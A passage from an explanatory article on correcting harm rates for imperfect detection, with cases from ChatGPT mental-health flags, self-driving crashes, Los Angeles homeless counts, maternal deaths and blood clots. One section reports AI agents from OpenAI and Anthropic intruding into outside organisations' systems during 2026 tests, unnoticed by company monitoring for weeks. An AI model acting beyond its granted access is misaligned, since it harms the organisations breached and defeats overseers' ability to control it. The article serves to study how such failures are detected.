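If the classifier's specificity were 99.93%, false positives alone could account for the whole psychosis figure. If it were 99.98%, the true number might be nearly twice the published one. The suicide figure varies less because it is larger, but the range is still almost fourfold.

A weekly figure for users is especially prone to false flags because each user sends many messages. Suppose a classifier reads messages one at a time, wrongly flags 1 in 100,000, and one flag is enough to count the user. A user who sends 50 harmless messages a week then has a 0.05% chance of being counted. At that rate, false flags would account for 50 of the 70 flagged users in the table. Heavy users would also appear more disturbed than light users simply because they write more. OpenAI does not explain how it gets from messages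 to a count of users, so its system may work differently.

A little work would remove much of this uncertainty. If clinicians read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users and confirmed 400, the verified rate for psychosis or mania would be 28 per 100,000, give or take about 1. Estimating the number missed would be harder, for the same reasons as with any rare harm, but the company could focus on unflagged conversations with high scores. Reviewers will sometimes disagree. In OpenAI's own research, clinicians rating ChatGPT's answers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, and judging a stranger's mental state from a chat may be no easier.

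OpenAI's test results can't show how many of these users get a poor answer. Its new model gave acceptable answers in 92% of difficult mental health conversations in an automated test, but the company had picked those conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers.

OpenAI also expects to keep changing its definitions and tools, and warns that future measurements may not be comparable with these. It could deal with that by running the old and new classifiers on the same week of conversations and publishing both results.

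### Intrusions found weeks or months later

Company logs also allow investigators to go back and look for failures that nobody noticed at the time. Several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 had begun weeks or months earlier:

| | When it happened | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on a German developers' website | 11 May to 2 July | Unclear; OpenAI noticed some irregular activity in May | Early September |
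| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it |
| Anthropic's Claude models in the systems of three organisations | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | 30 July |

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates both the attack and the company's discovery of it to July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces Anthropic's tests back to April. Mission Local reports that Meta has also disclosed unauthorised actions by its agents.

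All three cases involved models that the companies were testing or otherwise using internally, where monitoring should be easiest. Yet KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's tests. Agents were active on the German website for more than seven weeks, and outside researchers eventually counted 14,666 edits there by 3,103 agents. If monitoring can miss activity on that scale, a week without an alert is poor evidence that nothing happened.

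The company may also have had the evidence without recognising it. An alert in May adds little to a count if nobody connects it to an incident until later, so the sensitivity of monitoring depends on what staff do with alerts as well as on the software. A legal deadline that runs from the date of discovery doesn't shorten this part of the delay.

Disclosed incidents understate how well routine monitoring works, because when staff stop an agent before it reaches another company's systems, there may be nothing to disclose. A fair estimate of monitoring's sensitivity would need to include the intrusions it caught as well as those it missed. Outsiders have not had access to that information. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked.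 Only the last 7 of the 53 days of activity on the German website fall within that period.

Delays in discovery also distort any chart of incidents over time. Suppose 10 intrusions happen every month, and each undiscovered one has a 20% chance of being discovered each month. Investigators will have found about 2 of a month's intrusions after one month, about 5 after three and about 7 after six. A chart of known cases by the month they happened will therefore show a steep recent decline, even though the rate of intrusions is constant. Epidemiologists correct for this by dividing each recent month's count by the share of cases usually discovered in the time since that month. Three disclosures are far too few to estimate such shares for AI companies, and the correction leaves out cases that are never discovered.

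### Self-driving cars and unreported crashes

Self-driving cars are the only kind of AI system for which researchers have a well-developed way to correct for missed harms, and they mainly need to correct the count of human drivers' crashes. US regulators require companies to report crashes of their driverless vehicles, and the vehicles record almost everything. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a paper on the largest American operator's cars, included contacts at under 2 miles per hour and a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Human drivers rarely call the police about such minor contacts. The paper cites a 2010 estimate by the US road safety agency that 60% of crashes that damage only property go unreported.

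If that is right, police records have a sensitivity of 0.40 for these crashes and the multiplier is 2.5. Suppose driverless cars have 5 property-damage crashes per million miles and police records show 4 for human drivers. Without a correction, the driverless cars' crash rate looks 25% higher. Multiplying the human figure by 2.5 gives 10, which makes the driverless rate 50% lower. It would be 38% lower if human drivers failed to report half of their crashes, and 63% lower if they failed to report 70%. The correction reverses the comparison, so the conclusion depends on an estimate that may not fit the city or the decade in question.

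Researchers can avoid the multiplier by counting only police-reported crashes for both automated and human-driven cars, or make it matter less by counting crashes with injuries. Kusano and colleagues, several of whom work for Waymo, did both in a 2024 study. Over 7.1 million miles with no human driver, Waymo's cars had a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes than the human benchmark and an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury, according to a summary of the study in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The comparison allowed for vehicle type, road type and underreporting, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

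The reduction in injuries would still be large even if the correction were far off. If the human injury rate had been multiplied by 1.5, on the assumption that a third of injury crashes go unreported, but police actually hear about all of them, the reduction would be 70% instead of 80%. With a mistaken multiplier of 2.5, it would still be 50%.

The police-reported result depends on a different assumption, that the police hear about the same share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes. They might hear about a larger share of Waymo's, because someone hit by a driverless car has no driver to settle with. In that case the true reduction is larger than 55%. It would be smaller if people were less likely to call the police about a car that is covered in cameras and belongs to a company they can contact.

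A follow-up in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with reported injuries also fell significantly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which compares the mix of crash types in 2021–2024 instead of the rate per mile, found differences in the same direction. Underreporting probably also varies by type. A driver who hits a post at night can drive home, so police records may miss a larger share of single-vehicle crashes than of collisions between vehicles. If so, using one multiplier for all types would understate Waymo's advantage in single-vehicle crashes.

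Insurance claims provide a separate check, because a person can claim without calling the police. In a study by Di Lillo and colleagues, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Some of that difference might come from comparing new cars with old ones, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% against human drivers of latest-generation vehicles. Because some places are more dangerous to drive in than others, the researchers matched the human benchmark to the zip codes where Waymo operates.

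Claims data also miss some crashes. A human driver who flees the scene generates no liability claim, while a person hit by a Waymo car knows which company to claim against. Both differences make human drivers look safer by comparison, so they can't explain Waymo's lower claim rate. The data could be biased in Waymo's favour if the company paid some people directly before an insurer recorded a claim, but it would have to settle most of its cases that way to account for a gap of 88%.

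A more serious objection is that the same self-driving cars can look average or better than average, depending on which human drivers they are compared with. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the crash rates of self-driving cars in San Francisco with those of human Uber drivers. Cars with a safety driver on board crashed about as often as the Uber drivers, but less often than two research institutes had estimated for human drivers in reports for Cruise, a rival of Waymo. Waymo's driverless cars also had a lower crash rate than the human benchmark in this study, but the early driverless trials were small, and their lack of injury crashes could easily have been luck.

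By December 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver, three times as many as in the 2025 study, and they passed 200 million in February 2026. That is enough to measure injuries well but not deaths. Police records miss hardly any road deaths, so a comparison of deaths would need no multiplier, but deaths are rare. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, which would mean about two in 170.7 million miles. If Waymo's cars were twice as safe, the expected number would be one, and chance could easily produce zero, one or two in either case.

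## Comparing rates when detection differs

A detector that misses most cases can still show whether a harm has become rarer, or is rarer in one place than another, as long as it misses the same share of cases on both sides of the comparison. These comparisons don't require a multiplier to estimate the true number of cases.

### What the ratio of two counts measures

A verified count is the true number times the sensitivity, so dividing one verified rate by another gives

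apparent ratio = true ratio × ratio of sensitivities

Suppose 1,000 of a million cases are harmful in one year and 800 of a million in the next, and the detector catches 30% of harms in both years. The verified counts are 300 and 240. The counts fall by 20%, the same as the true rate, although each misses 70% of the harms.

Now suppose the detector's sensitivity rises from 0.30 to 0.45. The second count is then 360, which is 20% higher than the first even though the harm has fallen by 20%, because 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If sensitivity had risen only to 0.375, the two counts would have been equal, hiding the fall.

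Dividing each count by its own sensitivity fixes this, but makes the estimate much less precise. If researchers measure each sensitivity on 100 known harms, the corrected ratio of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 1.19, so they can't tell whether the harm has fallen. They would need about 520 known harms for each year to bring the upper end down to 1. With an unchanged detector, they can get an interval of 0.68 to 0.95 from the two counts alone, without knowing that the sensitivity was 0.30.

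Comparing unchecked counts can mislead even when the detector's specificity is constant. At a specificity of 0.999, the detector adds about 1,000 false flags each year, so roughly 300 true flags in the first year and 240 in the second become totals of 1,300 and 1,240. The true flags fall by a fifth, but the totals fall by only about 5%.

Comparisons between groups or products have the same problem. Earlier examples include COVID-19 deaths that officials missed more often in some ethnic groups, an LLM judge that was harsher on one model than on another, and crashes that human drivers did not report.

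### Tents and the Los Angeles homelessness count

Once a year, volunteers for the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) spend a few nights looking for people who live in tents, in vehicles or on the street. From 2021 to January 2026, the research organisation RAND also sent professional canvassers down every block of three neighbourhoods every two months. Two people covered each block independently, and staff recounted the block if the two totals differed by more than 10% (RAND, 2026).

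In 2022 and 2023 the official count was within 5% of RAND's, the Santa Monica Daily Press reports. It was 26% below RAND's in 2024 and 32% below in 2025, according to LAist's *LA's official homeless tally increasingly undercounts people on the streets*. If the number of people in these neighbourhoods had stayed the same from 2023 to 2025, the official count would still have fallen by roughly 30%.

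RAND's explanation is that homelessness has become harder to see. Abramson, Hunter and colleagues (2026) report in *Annual Trends Among the Unsheltered in Three Los Angeles Neighborhoods* that the number of people living in tents fell by 55% after 2021. For every four tents that disappeared, about three more people slept rough or in vehicles nearby. Volunteers easily spot a tent, but they may miss someone in a dark blanket behind a bus shelter and struggle to tell an occupied van from an empty one.

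A count can therefore lose sensitivity even if nobody changes the method. Suppose volunteers find 95% of people in tents and 50% of everyone else. If the share of people in tents falls from 80% to 30%, the overall sensitivity falls from 86% to 64%, and a population of the same size looks about a quarter smaller.

This is probably not the whole explanation, because LAHSA also changed its method in 2024, the year the gap opened. A report to Los Angeles County describes new staffing at the volunteers' deployment sites and a revised phone app, and an LAist investigation found shifting guidelines and technical problems. The explanation also doesn't fully fit the differences between neighbourhoods. Skid Row has 87% of the remaining tents, yet the official count was least complete there. In 2025 it found 61% of people in Skid Row, 76% in Venice and 81% in Hollywood, according to KFI AM 640's *Study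 Finds LA Homeless Count Undercounts 32% in Key Areas* (2025).

Those differences matter because the count influences how officials distribute more than $300 million. If they shared out money strictly by the official count, Skid Row would get 25% less per homeless person than Hollywood.

It is less clear whether the countywide trend is wrong. LAHSA reported that unsheltered homelessness fell by 9.5% in the two years to 2025. A 9.5% drop in the count's sensitivity would have produced that result even if the true number had not changed, and sensitivity fell about three times as much in RAND's three neighbourhoods. But these neighbourhoods contain only about a tenth of the homeless population. In a *Los Angeles Times* story carried by ArcaMax, RAND's Louis Abramson said that the mix of tents, vehicles and rough sleepers differs too much between areas to extrapolate, and that he was not disputing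 the decline. RAND's counts had also fallen in recent years.

The comparison between 2025 and 2026 may be more reliable. The official count of unsheltered people rose 7.9%, and RAND found a gap of about a third in both years. If sensitivity was equally stable elsewhere, the percentage change is about right, even though both counts are far too low.

### The checkbox on American death certificates

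A *maternal death* is one that occurs during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause related to the pregnancy. American doctors often left the pregnancy off the death certificate, and official statistics may have missed up to half of these deaths. Between 2003 and 2017, states gradually added a checkbox to the certificate to record whether the woman had been pregnant in the past year. According to the news organisation ProPublica, the maternal death rate rose from 9.7 per 100,000 births in 1999–2002 to 23.6 in 2018–2021.

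Some of the additional deaths were cases that the old certificates would have missed, and others were mistakes. In 2013, doctors ticked the pregnancy box for 147 people over 85. When the CDC compared a sample of checkbox deaths with hospital records, more than half were potential false positives. Mistaken ticks inflate the maternal death rate most at ages when many women die and few are pregnant.

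Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, compared death rates just before and just after each state added the checkbox. They estimated that it raised the rate by 9.6 per 100,000 births overall, and by 145 among women aged 40 and over. They then predicted what the national rate would have been if no state had the checkbox (10.3 in 1999 and 12.8 in 2017) or if every state had always had it (21.2 and 23.5). Both trends rose significantly, but after they adjusted for age, ethnicity and state, neither differed significantly from flat. The adjustment would remove any increase caused by mothers getting older, even though the additional deaths would be real.

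Nobody has verified all these deaths, so researchers have to take out the estimated false positives before dividing by the sensitivity. In one of Rossen and colleagues' scenarios, the old certificates had a sensitivity of 0.60 and 10% of the deaths they identified were false, while the new ones have a sensitivity of 0.80 and 35% are false. Under those assumptions, both predictions for 2017 become about 19 per 100,000. The same values turn the observed 9.7 for 1999–2002 into 14.6. The size of the increase since then depends on the share of false positives after the change:

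| False share with the checkbox | Corrected rate, 2018–2021 | Change since 1999–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 23.3 | +60% |
| 35% | 19.2 | +32% |
| 50% | 14.8 | +1% |

The top and bottom rows use findings from two studies cited in *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates*, one of four states and one of Texas. The sensitivity is also uncertain. *Incompleteness and misclassification of maternal death recording* pools four studies and estimates it at 61%, with an interval from 37% to 82%.

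In 2024 Joseph and colleagues proposed counting a death as maternal only if the certificate mentions pregnancy among the causes. By that method the rate barely changed, from 10.2 in 1999–2002 to 10.4 in 2018–2021. The CDC objected that this misses many maternal deaths, such as those where a doctor ticks the pregnancy box but writes only "hypertension" as the cause. Joseph agreed that his rates were probably too low but considered the method the best available for measuring the trend.

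That defence works only if doctors mention pregnancy among the causes as often as they used to. If some of them now think ticking the pregnancy box is enough, the method's sensitivity has fallen and could be hiding a real increase. If the box reminds them to write more, sensitivity has risen and could be producing a false increase.

In *Trends in Maternal, Fetal and Infant Mortality in the United States, 2000-2023*, Park, Bilinski and colleagues (2025) compared states that had added the box with states that had not yet added it. They attributed 66% of the increase from 2000 to 2019 to the box, with an interval from 14% to 117%. The remaining change was a rise of 3.5 deaths per 100,000 births, with an interval from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 8.8.

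Other researchers attribute less to the checkbox. *Population-level factors associated with maternal mortality in the United States, 1997–2012* attributes 31% of the increase to it. *Pregnancy-related death rates by county, race, and ethnicity in the US, 2000–2019* argues that the box can't explain everything because rates kept rising after 2007, when half of the states had it. This is weak evidence, since the other half added the box later, which alone would have kept the national rate rising. On the other side, the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How the false narrative of skyrocketing maternal mortality gained traction* (2024) notes that another CDC tracking system showed no similar increase, although that system also draws on death certificates.

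Most of the increase before the pandemic therefore probably came from the change in detection, but a modest real rise is possible. The evidence for a peak in 2021 is much stronger. Park and colleagues tracked deaths with specific causes, which the checkbox had hardly affected. The rate of these deaths nearly doubled to 18.9 in 2021 and fell to 10.2 in 2022.

The official rate also peaked in 2021, at 32.9, and fell to 17.9 in 2024, close to its 2018 level of 17.4 (Hoyert 2026, *Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024*). Part of this fall may again come from a change in detection, because in 2023 the CDC began requiring states to verify some of the ticked boxes.

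The dispute affects comparisons between groups much less. In 2024 the official rate for Black women was 44.8, about three times the 14.2 for white women, and Joseph's method also shows a large gap.

### Hospitals that look harder for blood clots

Seriously ill or injured patients can develop blood clots in the deep veins of the legs. If a clot breaks loose and reaches the lungs, it can kill. Many leg clots cause no symptoms, so hospitals find them only if they look. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study in which staff scanned trauma patients every week. Doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots the scans found, so testing only when they suspected a clot would have found about one in seven.

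*Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of studies of patients with serious head injuries, shows how strongly the recorded rate depends on testing:

| How staff looked for clots | Patients with a recorded clot |
|---|---|
| Tests only when there was a clinical reason | 5.5% |
| One scheduled scan on day 7 | 15.1% |
| Scans twice a week in intensive care | 20.7% |

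Each of the two higher figures comes from a single group of patients, and those patients may have differed in other ways. But suppose two hospitals have equally ill patients and differ only in their testing. The one that scans twice a week will report nearly four times as many clots as the one that waits for symptoms. If it then prevents a third of its clots, it will still report a rate of 13.8%, 2.5 times the other hospital's.

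*Incidences and variations of hospital acquired venous thromboembolism in Australian hospitals* found large differences between hospitals and suggested that diagnosis, prevention and treatment could be improved. It recommended considering public reporting so that hospitals can compare themselves. Without data on how often each hospital scans its patients, such a comparison could give the worst rank to the hospitals that check most carefully for clots.

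Hospitals could instead compare only clots that reach the lungs. According to the head injury review, routine scanning finds more leg clots without reducing the number of lung clots, so many of the extra leg clots may not matter. But lung clots are less common, and finding them also depends on testing.

### Who gains from looking less

The hospital that scans twice a week could cut its reported clot rate by almost three-quarters if it went back to waiting for symptoms. This would save money but wouldn't prevent any clots. Anyone judged on a raw count has the same incentive to look less, including an AI company that could search its logs for intrusions when a rival doesn't.

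Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. A manager who sees the rate fall after cutting a screening programme may believe that care has improved. In Los Angeles, the Los Angeles Mayor's Office cited the official count as showing a 17.5% fall in street homelessness since the mayor took office. Clearing tents can lower that count even when the people who lived in them are still on the street. (Funding gives neighbourhoods the opposite incentive, since those with higher counts get more money.)

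Regulators could require every hospital to use the same detection protocol, perhaps scanning 200 randomly chosen patients on day 7. If 15% had clots, the 95% interval would run from about 10% to 20%, which is too wide to rank most hospitals. Doctors might also feel obliged to treat harmless clots with blood thinners, which can be dangerous after a head injury. Even with the same protocol, sensitivity could fall if the cases themselves became harder to find, as they did when people in Los Angeles moved out of tents.

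When a detector has to change, its operators can run the old and new versions on the same cases for a while. In the example at the start of this section, the new detector would have found 450 harms in the first year instead of 300, or 1.5 times as many. Dividing the second year's 360 by 1.5 gives 240, which restores the fall of a fifth. US statisticians later did something similar by recoding maternal deaths from 2015 and 2016 as if the checkbox didn't exist. They counted about three times as many maternal deaths with the checkbox as without it, but more than 14 times as many among women aged 40 and over. A single correction factor would therefore become wrong as the ages of mothers changed. Operators also can't tell from the overlap which version is closer to the truth.

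Independent audits can reveal that, but only where auditors look and only while somebody pays them. RAND chose three neighbourhoods that had been centres of the homelessness crisis, so its results don't give the official count's sensitivity for the whole city. Its counts ended in January 2026, and LAist reports that RAND is seeking money to restart them. Auditors could measure the official count's overall sensitivity, with less fieldwork in any one place, if they picked blocks at random across the city and did not announce them beforehand.

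Regulators could remove some of the incentive to look less for harms by rewarding detection. They could measure it as the share of harms found by auditors that the organisation had already recorded, which falls when the organisation looks less. This is a better measure than the number of reports, because rewarding that number encourages people to report trivial events. An organisation could still score well by flagging almost everything, so the auditors would have to check some of its flags too.

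### What a published rate should state

Readers can't judge whether two rates are comparable unless the publishers explain how they obtained them. For the second year of the example, with an automated judge as the detector, the publishers could state:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Denominator | 1,000,000 cases, all those handled during the year |
| Detector and its version | Judge version 2, with one threshold all year; the previous year's figure used version 1 |
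| How flags were verified | Two reviewers read every flag and confirmed 360 harms |
| Measured sensitivity | 0.45, from 45 of 100 known harms (95% interval 0.35 to 0.55) |
| Correction | 360 ÷ 0.45 = 800 harms per million (95% interval about 630 to 1,020) |
| Result under worse assumptions | 1,200 per million if the judge catches only 30% of real harms |

Publishers can also let readers choose the assumptions. A web tool that accompanies Rossen and colleagues' report, CDC's *Maternal Mortality*, shows how the maternal death rate changes for sensitivities between 0.4 and 1 and for false shares between zero and 75%. When the main claim is a comparison, publishers should state how much the sensitivity would have to change to erase the difference. For the reported fall in homelessness across Los Angeles County, a 9.5% drop in sensitivity would be enough.
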